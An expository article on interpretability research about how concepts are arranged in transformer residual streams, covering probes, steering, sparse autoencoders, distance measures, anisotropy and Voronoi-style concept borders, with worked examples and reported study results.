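# Semantic neighbourhoods and concept boundaries in the residual stream of transformers

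## Activations, concepts and two kinds of boundary

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so researchers can study these lists geometrically. Those who work on semantic neighbourhoods and concept boundaries ask which points lie close together, whether texts about animals occupy a different part of the space from texts about machines, and where one part ends and the next begins.

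Interest in this geometry predates the transformer. In 2013, researchers working on an earlier kind of network found that its word vectors followed a rough arithmetic, with "king" minus "queen" close to "man" minus "woman". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a later wave of work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained small classifiers, or probes, to recover information from internal vectors, such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Recovering information this way doesn't show whether the network uses it, so the word "boundary" has two meanings in the field.

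### The residual stream

A multilingual model should continue the prompt "The capital of China is" with "Beijing" and its Chinese counterpart, 中国的首都是, with 北京. The two prompts involve the same fact and differ only in language, so they are a useful example for most of what follows.

The model first looks up a vector for each token in a learned table, the embedding. From there on each token position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can come to hold something about "China". The feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone. Both blocks read the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, and both write to it by adding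 their result. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step as

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ(…)

where hⱼ is the vector after layer j and fⱼ is whatever the layer computes from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and an addition stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

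An activation is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a language model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions. A ten-token sentence yields 320 activations in this model, each a point in the same space. The individual coordinates of these points have no guaranteed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so any structure has to lie in directions and distances.

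Normalisation makes distances between activations harder to interpret. Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size (some versions also subtract its average first), but the vector in the stream keeps its own length. If an activation is doubled, the block receives practically the same input and adds a vector of about the same size as before, but this addition changes the longer vector's direction less. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, ran into this problem when they explored the space along straight lines. Far along a line, the activations became so long that the layers did little more than add a constant. They moved along circles around the origin instead, which kept the length fixed.

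After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token from the last position, the only one that can attend to the whole text.

### Turning a concept into data

Activations in the residual stream are unlabelled, so an experimenter who wants to locate "Chinese" has to supply data that defines what counts as Chinese. There are a few ways to do this.

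The plainest is a set of labelled texts. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making models answer in a chosen one of 32 languages, includes a probe trained on 100,000 activations from the target language and 100,000 from others. Contrasting pairs give tighter control. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) runs matched texts in two languages through a model, averages the activations of each text over its token positions, and then averages the differences:

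v = (1/N) Σ (h_Chinese − h_English)

This v is a contrastive direction. The pairing matters because Chinese and English web pages differ in subject as well as language, and a difference between unmatched averages can reflect both. To condense a text into a single vector, averaging over all positions consistently worked better in that study than taking the last one.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. The experimenter collects a great many activations without labels and trains a small network to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, an encoder turns the activation a into a list of coefficients z, with negative values set to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as â = Dz + b. The columns of D are the dictionary directions. Training minimises

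‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many coefficients at once. Someone interprets a given coefficient only afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is large and deciding that it stands for, say, Chinese place names. Zhao calls the result a proposal. If two properties always occur together in the training texts, the reconstruction objective cannot reliably separate them, and other dictionaries would also work.

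The choice of labels can decide whether a linear probe succeeds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a much-cited experiment on a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the discs were relabelled as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, probes on the same network reached 99 per cent. A researcher who had tried only the first labelling might have concluded that the network had no simple geometric representation of the board.

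### Why a direction fixes no boundary

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the text. A model can have many more concept vectors than dimensions if only a few are active at a time and it can still work with some interference between them. This arrangement, called superposition, is why researchers expect a large dictionary to help.

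The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which in some models lie on a spiral. The weak version says only that some concepts are directions. No counterexample can refute it, because one can always reply that the concept in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one concept at a time and specifying the model, the layer and the set of texts. That seems right, and it applies equally to claims about boundaries.

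Even where the hypothesis holds, it does not determine where along a direction the boundary between two concepts lies. Suppose that v points from English towards Chinese, and that each activation h is scored by its projection onto v, v·h. If the English activations score between −4 and −1 and the Chinese ones between 2 and 6, any threshold between −1 and 2 separates the two perfectly. Each threshold corresponds to a different flat surface perpendicular to v. A half-translated sentence that scores 0 counts as English under some of these thresholds and Chinese under others. The midpoint between the two average scores is a natural choice, but the hypothesis does not require it, and different data would move it. A linear probe sets the threshold by learning an offset b along with its weights w, and classifies an activation as Chinese when w·h + b is above zero.

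*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains in detail why contrastive directions and probe weights are different mathematical objects, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. A contrastive direction is a displacement that can be added to an activation, while probe weights are a rule for scoring activations. Stretching or skewing the space by a matrix A changes displacements by A and scoring rules by its inverse transpose. Treating one as the other therefore requires assuming a particular way of measuring lengths and angles. The difference matters in practice when people change activations.

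### Patching and steering

Patching replaces an activation during a run and lets the remaining layers compute from the replacement. In the running example, we would run the Chinese prompt, save the activation at its last position after some layer, and substitute it at the last position after the same layer in the run on the English prompt. If the model now answers 北京, the saved activation carried the output language, and later computation used it. A common score divides the recovered effect by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs, so 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Patching the last position after the last layer always succeeds because it replaces everything the prediction depends on, so the informative result is how early patching begins to work.

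Dumas and colleagues patched activations between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They took activations from a prompt asking for "book" in Italian and inserted them into one asking for "lemon" in Chinese, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. Patches up to layer 11 changed little, and the model still gave the Chinese for lemon. From layer 12 to about 16 it gave "limone", Italian for lemon, and after that "libro", Italian for book. So in this task the output language settles in the residual stream several layers before the concept to be translated. Zhao warns that a single successful patch does not make the patched activation the only cause, and that a failed one may just mean some other part of the network does the same job.

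Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, usually by replacing h with h + αv, where v is a contrastive direction and α sets the strength. Adding the English-to-Chinese direction while the model processes "The capital of China is" should produce an answer in Chinese, and often does. *CLaS-Bench* scores steering out of 100, based on whether the output is in the right language and still answers the question. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later model in the same family, the contrastive direction scored 97.6 for Chinese, and the probe's weights, used as the direction instead, scored 92.3. For Greek, the contrastive direction scored 88.4, but the probe's weights scored only 9.0, even though they were trained to distinguish Greek from other languages. The averages over all 32 languages were 84.5 and 48.6 respectively. The benchmark tuned each method separately, so a badly chosen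 strength is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Two kinds of boundary

A probe boundary is the decision boundary of a classifier trained on a model's activations at a given layer, using data labelled for a concept. For a linear probe with two classes, it is the set of activations h where w·h + b = 0, with w the probe's weights and b its bias. With more classes, it is the set of activations where the two highest scores tie. Every linear probe whose weights are not all zero has a boundary, even if the labels are meaningless, and that boundary extends into parts of the space that no text reaches.

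An output boundary is a property of the model. It is a place on a path through activation space where the output of later layers, F(h), changes much faster per unit of movement in the activation h than it does on either side. For a fixed text, position and layer, F(h) is what the remaining layers produce when the activation there is h and everything else entering those layers is unchanged. This output may be the activation at a later layer or the final probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues measure the rate of change along their circles as the length of the derivative of the later activation with respect to the angle. Researchers call an area where the rate stays low a stable region, or a basin when later layers draw its points together.

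This second definition uses no labels, but the experimenter still chooses the path, where to read the result, and how tall a peak must be to count. Finding out which concept changes at a peak, if any, takes further work.

A model could have a perfect probe boundary and no output boundary. Suppose a model records whether a text came from a newspaper along one direction d of its residual stream, as +5 if it did and −5 if not. Every later matrix, including the unembedding, gives d zero weight, and no later layer writes to it. A probe that reads d classifies every text correctly, with its boundary at zero. If an activation is moved from +5 to −5, the later activations shift along d by the same amount, and the predicted probabilities don't change, apart from a small effect of normalisation. This effect arises because the stored value adds to the vector's length, but among thousands of dimensions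 it is faint, and it has no jump at zero.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, give a more everyday example of this distinction. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction in more technical terms, between forming a representation and using it.

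Ordinary language models contain places much like the imagined one. After the last layer, the activation at "China" in the example prompt feeds only the prediction of the token after "China". A probe may well find the country there, but changing that activation cannot affect the prediction after "is", where the prompt continues. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports something similar in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count accurately from the vectors at the objects, but those vectors had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, a probe could decode the count only weakly from those vectors, yet changing them changed the answer.

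Less clear-cut cases are probably more common. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) finds that when a model had picked the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The unembedding may still use the information about the right answer in such a case but give the wrong one a higher score. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into sparse autoencoder directions and ranks them twice, by how much a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the directions the probe relied on had little effect on the choice, but a smaller group consistently influenced both.

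## Which concepts are near each other, and which share a border

To find which concepts lie near "dog" in the residual stream, a researcher needs a list of candidate concepts, a vector for each and a way to measure distance. The k nearest neighbours of "dog" are the k candidates with the smallest distance to it. They may still be far away, and adding candidates to the list can displace any of them. The neighbours also depend on the layer the vectors come from and on the distance measure.

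### Three ways to measure distance

Most studies use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which also depends on length:

d(a, b) = ‖a − b‖ = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

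Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

d_M(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − b))

Here C is the covariance matrix of the activations. A difference between a and b counts for less along directions in which the activations vary more.

The choice of distance measure can reverse the order of a concept's neighbours. Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (10, 0) and c = (1, 1). The nearest neighbour of a is c by Euclidean distance, at 1 against 9 for b, but b by cosine similarity, at 1 against 0.71 for c. If the activations are uncorrelated across the two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, b is also nearer by Mahalanobis distance, at 0.9 against 10 for c. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) finds that such reversals can happen in real models too.

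Unlike the other two measures, Mahalanobis distance stays the same when the whole space is stretched or skewed, because the covariance matrix C changes to match. But in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, C has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate. The distance also requires the inverse of C, which doesn't exist with fewer than 4,097 activations unless the researcher adjusts C.

The measure also affects how neighbourhoods appear to develop from layer to layer. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) follows activations towards their endpoints and, at each layer, counts the competitors, which are other endpoints nearer to the activation than its own. An activation can turn steadily towards its endpoint while the Euclidean distance between them barely changes, because a change in its length can offset the turn. Even when the number of competitors falls between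 two layers, new endpoints may have entered the neighbourhood as others left.

### Anisotropy and its remedy

Activations tend to share a large common component, and a few directions carry most of their variance. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy and measure it with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

The share of variance held by a few directions varies a great deal between models. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that the top 50 components of activations from a finetuned Llama 3.1 8B held 47 per cent of the variance for toxic texts and 40 per cent for safe ones. If the variance were spread evenly, 50 directions out of 4,096 would hold 1.2 per cent. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports more extreme cases among 21 models.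 In some of them, two components covered 98 per cent of the variance at the layer under study, whether the stream had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Randomly chosen activations had an average cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.99.

Two random activations can have a cosine of 0.99 solely because they share a large component. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two activations with identical individual parts have a cosine of 1, and two with opposite parts still have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. All differences between concepts therefore fall within a cosine range of about 0.02. The common vector doesn't change the order of the neighbours here, but that order becomes less reliable when the dominant components vary from word to word for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports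 that Mu and Viswanath found this in 2018 in word vectors, whose top components encoded word frequency.

Mu and Viswanath's remedy goes by the name "all-but-the-top". The researcher subtracts the average activation μ and then removes the first r principal components u₁ … uᵣ:

h′ = (h − μ) − Σⱼ (uⱼ·(h − μ)) uⱼ

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested the removal of dominant directions on nine encoders that had a few of them. Cosine's mean Spearman correlation (a correlation of rank orders) on the paper's similarity tests rose from 0.324 to 0.364 with one direction removed, and to 0.417 with ten removed. Removing ten also erased 87 per cent of the best alternative measure's advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions erased only 10 per cent, so the dominant directions were the cause of cosine's disadvantage. BGE-large, an encoder without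 dominant directions, lost a little accuracy when its leading directions were removed.

That last result is a reason not to apply the remedy by default, and *Learning What to Forget* provides a stronger one. In its data, the first two components carried a disproportionate share of the difference between toxic and safe texts, so removing them to "clean" the space would have discarded much of the toxicity concept. Many studies only subtract the average, which is a milder step.

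### Neighbours and word associations

Psychologists have long mapped word meaning by asking people what a word brings to mind. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave such tasks to eight instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's answers with its activations to test whether its behaviour reveals its internal neighbourhoods. The study had no human participants.

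The vocabulary was 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two candidates most closely related to the cue. The candidates came from a shuffled list of all the other nouns, so 313 trials per cue paired it with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, and repeated this 126 times. The two tasks came to more than 17.5 million trials. Schiekiera and colleagues tabulated how often each cue led to each response, gave less weight to responses that were common across cues, and called two cues similar if their rows in the table had high cosine similarity.

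To measure similarity inside the model, they took the activations for each noun after every layer, subtracted the average and computed cosines. They extracted the activations in four ways: from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", from the instructions for each of the two tasks, and by averaging over 50 web sentences containing the noun.

They then compared the results by neighbour overlap at k, the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that two similarity measures have in common:

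NN@k(i) = |N_k(i) ∩ N′_k(i)| / k

N_k(i) is the set of word i's k nearest neighbours by one measure, and N′_k(i) is the set by the other. They also correlated the similarities across 500,000 word pairs, most of which are not close neighbours. For comparison, they used FastText (an older method that gives each word one fixed vector), BERT (an early transformer) and the average similarities inside the seven other models.

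| Compared with the model's activations | Correlation over word pairs | Overlap at k = 5 | Overlap at k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 | below 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Random neighbours (calculated) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The last row changes how the other rows should be interpreted. As the neighbourhood size k grows from 5 to 200 words, forced-choice overlap rises from 0.20 to 0.29, but agreement falls from about 200 times chance to about 7 times. This is because two random sets of 5 words out of 4,999 share 0.1 per cent of their members on average, while two random sets of 200 share 4 per cent. An overlap score therefore means little without k and the vocabulary size.

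According to the study, forced choice did better than free association mainly because its data are easier to compare across cues. All cues draw their answers from the same fixed set of words, whereas free answers are spread over a vast vocabulary and overlap little. The weak free-association score is therefore poor evidence that activations lack associative structure. The strongest agreement was with other models' activations, which suggests that models from different developers share about half of a noun's closest neighbours.

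The correlation with forced choice also depended on the text used to extract the activations, averaging 0.46 for either task's instructions and 0.35 for web sentences. The best layer was about 30 per cent of the way through the network for the three short prompts and about 72 per cent for the web sentences. Subtracting the average raised the explained variance from 0.503 to 0.587 in a regression that predicted similarities for unseen words.

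### Neighbours among sentence completions

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, did use human data. They took 3,085 unfinished English sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence. They also collected completions of the same sentences from Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text.

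Jacobs and Grobol built a semantic space from each set of completions. They ran the completed sentences through Pythia-2.8B, averaged each word's last-layer activations over all the sentences it had completed, and found its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. In the human completions, the five nearest neighbours of "bee" were moth, mosquito, spider, bug and bird. In Pythia-2.8B's completions, they were moth, mosquito, insect, bug and spider.

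The two lists share four words out of five, so NN@5 is 0.8. Jacobs and Grobol used a stricter score, the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, here 4/6, or 0.67. At k = 20, the average Jaccard overlap with the human space was 48.7 per cent for the completions of Pythia-70M and 49.8 per cent for those of Pythia-2.8B. Both correspond to about 13 shared neighbours out of 20. The upward trend with model size was statistically significant but tiny, and it disappeared in smaller neighbourhoods.

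Pythia-2.8B computed every activation, including those for the human completions, so "size" refers only to the model that wrote the words. The flat result shows that a 70-million-parameter model puts words into contexts similar enough to produce much the same neighbours once a larger model has embedded them. It does not show that small and large models resemble people almost equally in how they arrange concepts, because the smaller model's own activations were never measured. Using one embedding model for both sides also helps to explain why the scores are so much higher than those for forced choice.

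### How context moves a concept

A word's neighbours depend on the sentence around it, sometimes more than on the word itself. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Garcia with sentences such as "we're going to the airport by coach". Replacing "coach" with "bus" should change BERT's vector less than replacing it with "bicycle". This happened in fewer than half of such cases, and a method with one fixed vector per word did better.

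Nearness also doesn't show how two words are related, since "dog" is close to both "cat" and "leash". Cao and colleagues used probes to test whether words with different relations to a target occupy different regions around it, covering six relations and more than 6.8 million examples. One-way relations, such as a kind to its category or a part to its whole, had fairly distinct regions. The results were less clear for synonyms and antonyms, so cosine similarity is a doubtful way to tell whether two words agree or conflict in meaning.

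Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied the movement itself in 23 base models from six families. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and in five others that directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. The displacement of a word w in context τ is

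φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

where r is the word's activation and τ₀ the neutral prompt. Words in dense neighbourhoods moved less, relative to the length of their vectors. Across the four models and three depths that Hu and colleagues tabulate, the rank correlation between density and displacement lay between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones.

The density effect is consistent but modest, because correlations of this size account for at most a tenth of the variation in ranks. Hu and colleagues measured density in Word2Vec, an older set of fixed word vectors, rather than in the models' own activations. The result therefore links how crowded a word's meaning is in ordinary usage to how far the word moves in a model.

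If every word moved by the same vector, all Euclidean neighbourhoods would stay intact. Measurements by Hu and colleagues suggest that context shifts words in a shared direction but also changes their positions relative to one another. The displacements lie roughly 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas unrelated directions would lie near 90. Hu and colleagues argue that no single direction dominates, because the first principal component of the displacements explains only 7 to 15 per cent of their variance. But a principal component describes variation around the average, so this figure cannot rule out a shared shift.

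The rearrangement follows a pattern that different models share. Hu and colleagues predicted the displacement of held-out words in three models by averaging the displacements of other words in the same model, weighted by similarities inside Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions correlated with the true displacements, and shuffling the weights reduced the correlation to around zero. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) finds a related pattern in lists of words that illustrate a concept. Displacement vectors from two lists for the same concept resembled each other more than vectors from lists for different concepts, even though the lists shared no tokens.

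### Neighbour lists of dictionary features

The studies so far start from words. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions that serve as candidate concepts, which researchers often call features. Two features are near each other if their directions have a high cosine similarity. In 2024 Anthropic published lists of such neighbours for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, from dictionaries with millions of features. The neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, included features for Alcatraz Island and other things connected with San Francisco. The lists were persuasive, and they made it possible to browse a model's concepts without choosing a vocabulary in advance.

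Later work tested whether a second dictionary would give the same lists. Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and different seeds produce different dictionaries for the same activations. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares each feature with all the features in dictionaries from other seeds. It labels a feature stable if its best match has a cosine of at least 0.7 in every other dictionary, and unstable if no match reaches 0.7 in any of them. This standard is generous because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees and several features may share the same match. The paper links stability to how crowded a feature's surroundings are, so instability is not spread evenly over the dictionary.

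*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows that unstable features rarely reappear under another seed, but that the low-dimensional space they span does reappear. Different seeds apparently divide the same space differently. An unstable feature's neighbour list is therefore a more reliable guide to its general area than to its individual neighbours, and a claim that one such feature is the closest to another needs a check on a second seed.

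### Sharing a border

How close two concepts are does not determine whether they share a border, since a third concept can lie between two close ones and distant ones can have nothing between them. We can define borders by giving each concept a centre, such as the average of its activations, and assigning every point in the space to the concept with the nearest centre. The points assigned to a concept form its Voronoi cell. Two cells share a border if some points are equally close to both centres and farther from all others.

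Suppose four centres lie in a plane, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (2, 0) and D at (0, 5). A and C are 2 apart but share no border, because every point equidistant from them has a first coordinate of 1 and is nearer to B. A and D are 5 apart but do share a border. At (0, 2.5), both are 2.5 away and the next nearest centre, B, is about 2.7 away.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a language model's final activations into similar cells by assigning each activation to the token with the highest logit, so a border is where two tokens tie for the top prediction. The paper equates these cells with nearest-centre cells when the model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding and adds no offsets. This holds only if all token vectors e have the same length, because the squared distance from an activation h to a token vector is ‖h − e‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·e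 + ‖e‖², and the logit h·e leaves out the ‖e‖² term, which favours short vectors.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) gives the general form. Token j, with unembedding vector Wⱼ and offset bⱼ, has its centre at Wⱼ/2 and a weight νⱼ = bⱼ + ¼‖Wⱼ‖². A point h belongs to the cell of the token with the smallest value of ‖h − Wⱼ/2‖² − νⱼ. Ma and Wolfinger treat each cell as a concept and a category such as "pet" as the union of the cells for tokens such as "dog", "cat" and "bird". The predicted token changes at the border between two cells, but the probabilities just on either side are almost equal, so the border need not be an output boundary.

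In high dimensions adjacency loses most of its meaning. Consider how the squared distances from a point h to two centres differ:

‖h − cᵢ‖² − ‖h − cⱼ‖² = 2h·(cⱼ − cᵢ) + ‖cᵢ‖² − ‖cⱼ‖²

This is linear in h. If the centres are affinely independent (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), we can choose h to give these differences any values. In particular, we can make h equidistant from any two centres and farther from all the others, so every pair of cells shares a border. Up to d + 1 centres in d dimensions are generally affinely independent. The weights in Ma and Wolfinger's version only add constants, so the argument still holds.

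Schiekiera and colleagues studied 5,000 nouns in several models, including phi-4, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Unless the nouns' vectors are affinely dependent, all 12.5 million pairs of nouns share a border there, so "dog" borders "tax" as well as "cat". Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, too few to guarantee this for the full list, but under the same condition it still holds for any 4,097 of the nouns. Ma and Wolfinger point to a similar problem in earlier work, where geometric structures that seemed to reflect meaning also appeared for random sets of concepts.

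Many of these borders lie far from any activation a model produces. In the example above, the centres A and C are 2 units apart. If B moves up by just a hundredth, to (1, 0.01), A and C gain a shared border, but it begins about 50 units below the centres, where no activation would fall.

It is more useful to ask which cells a path crosses. For a straight line between two centres i and j it is enough to check the midpoint, because Voronoi cells are convex. The line passes through another cell if some third centre m is nearer to the midpoint than i and j are, which happens exactly when

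d(i, m)² + d(j, m)² < d(i, j)²

By this test, B lies between A and C both before and after the nudge. But when all concepts are about equally far apart, the left side is about twice the right side, and no concept lies between any two others. A straight line can also pass outside the region that real activations occupy, so the test still needs support from activations on actual texts.

*Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) works with such activations. It measures the margin of each final activation, which is the gap between its two highest logits and shrinks to zero at a border. It then estimates what share of the activations from a body of text have a margin below a threshold ε. Under certain smoothness conditions, that share should grow in proportion to ε when ε is small. Recording the top two tokens at each low-margin activation would also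 show which borders the activations from ordinary text come near.

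## The size and shape of one concept's region

A nearest-centre cell defines which points in activation space count as a given concept, but not where in the cell the concept's activations lie. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along perpendicular axes, describe how those activations are spread. The activations lie at nearly the same point if all the eigenvalues are close to zero, form a round cloud if the eigenvalues are roughly equal, and stretch much farther in some directions than in others if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

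Estimating the size and shape of a concept's region requires many texts that express the concept in different ways. *Meaning Contracts* builds two collections of such texts and runs them through four models with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters: Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 4 E4B.

### Translations and paraphrases

The first collection has 1,200 sentences about 40 properties, such as "hot", from ten domains. Each property has six sentences in each of English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. Two of the six are plain statements with exact counterparts in the other languages, such as "The object is hot" and "Das Objekt ist heiß". The other four express the property more freely, as in "It has a very high temperature" or "You would burn yourself on it". Native speakers from outside the project checked whether the non-English sentences expressed the intended property,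 and agreed with the labels in 94.5 per cent of 960 judgements.

The paper averages each sentence's activations over its tokens and tests whether sentences with closer meanings have closer activations. Two sentences about the same property should be closest, followed by sentences about two properties from one domain ("hot" and "cold"), then sentences about properties from different domains. To pass, same-property pairs must be closer on average than same-domain pairs, even when the same-property sentences are in different languages and the same-domain sentences are in the same language. With cosine similarity on unprocessed activations, three of the models failed at every layer, and Gemma passed at two of its 43 layers. Language dominated the geometry, so sentences in the same language tended to have similar activations whatever they meant.

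Removing enough of the leading principal components revealed the order by meaning. No layer passed with one to three components removed. With ten removed, 15 of 33 layers passed in Pythia, 24 of 29 in Llama, 28 of 37 in Qwen and 17 of 43 in Gemma (counting the embedding as a layer). But Gemma's count fell from 12 to 6 between four and six components before rising again, so testing only one setting could have led to a different conclusion about that model.

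A retrieval test measures how much the removal helps. For each sentence in one language, it takes the nearest of 40 candidates in another language and checks whether that candidate is the matching sentence. Guessing would succeed 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct, unprocessed | Correct, components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 34.6% | 72.6% |
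| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.0% | 33.0% |

These figures come from halfway through each network, a depth fixed in advance. Gemma's gain is small partly because of that choice, since Gemma reached 70.0 per cent at a depth of 35 per cent. Retrieval improved for every language. Averaged over the models, retrieval after removal ranged from 37 per cent for Arabic to 62 per cent for English.

### Why the two measures disagree

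Mahalanobis distance ranks the same sentence pairs differently. Exact translations are still closest, but pairs about different properties come next, even when the properties belong to different domains, and free paraphrases of one property are farthest apart. It seems absurd that two ways of saying "hot" should be farther apart than a remark about heat and a remark about a rough surface. In unprocessed activations, however, this order held at 84 to 100 per cent of layers, depending on the model.

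A two-dimensional example shows how both orders can be right. Suppose the first axis carries the topic and has a standard deviation of 10 over all sentences, while the second carries some detail of wording and has a standard deviation of 1. "The object is hot" lies at (10, 2), its German translation at (9, 2), a free paraphrase at (10, −2), and a sentence about a rough surface at (−10, 2).

| "The object is hot" compared with | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
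|---|---|---|
| its translation | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| a free paraphrase | 0.92 | 4 |
| a sentence from another domain | −0.92 | 2 |

The paraphrase differs by 4 units in wording and the sentence on another topic by 20 units in topic, so the paraphrase stays closer under cosine similarity, which here depends mostly on the large first coordinate. Mahalanobis distance measures these differences in standard deviations, so the 20 units of topic become 2, the 4 units of wording remain 4, and the paraphrase is farther away. A concept can therefore occupy a small part of the space in absolute terms and still spread widely along directions in which sentences otherwise hardly vary.

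The size of the reversal in the real data can be judged against the distance between a typical pair, which is about 16 in any model. The paper keeps the 128 directions with the largest variance, because 1,200 sentences are too few to estimate the rest, and it takes the variances from these same sentences. The average squared distance over all pairs is therefore always 2 × 128 = 256, and the square root of that is 16. Over a band of layers in each model, exact translations averaged between 9.6 and 11.5. Paraphrases that made the same point in two languages ("It has a very high temperature" and its German version) averaged 12.7 to 15.4, which is still closer than typical. Only paraphrases that took a different angle on the property, such as the temperature in one sentence and the burn in the other, averaged more than 16, at 16.9 to 17.4.

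The mix of sentences probably accounts for much of that excess. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average activations for two properties, and s₁ and s₂ the total variances around them, all in Mahalanobis units. The average squared distance between a sentence about one property and a sentence about the other is

s₁ + s₂ + ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

For two sentences drawn independently from the first property, it is 2s₁. Averaged over many properties, the figure for different properties cannot be smaller, because it includes the same spread plus the gap between the averages. Apart from a small correction for finite samples, this holds as long as both comparisons use the same kinds of sentence. In *Meaning Contracts*, the different-property pairs also include plain statements such as "The object is hot" and "The object is cold", whose wording varies less than that of free paraphrases. So the reversal is better evidence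 that free wording spreads activations in unusual directions than that remarks about heat resemble each other less than they resemble remarks about roughness.

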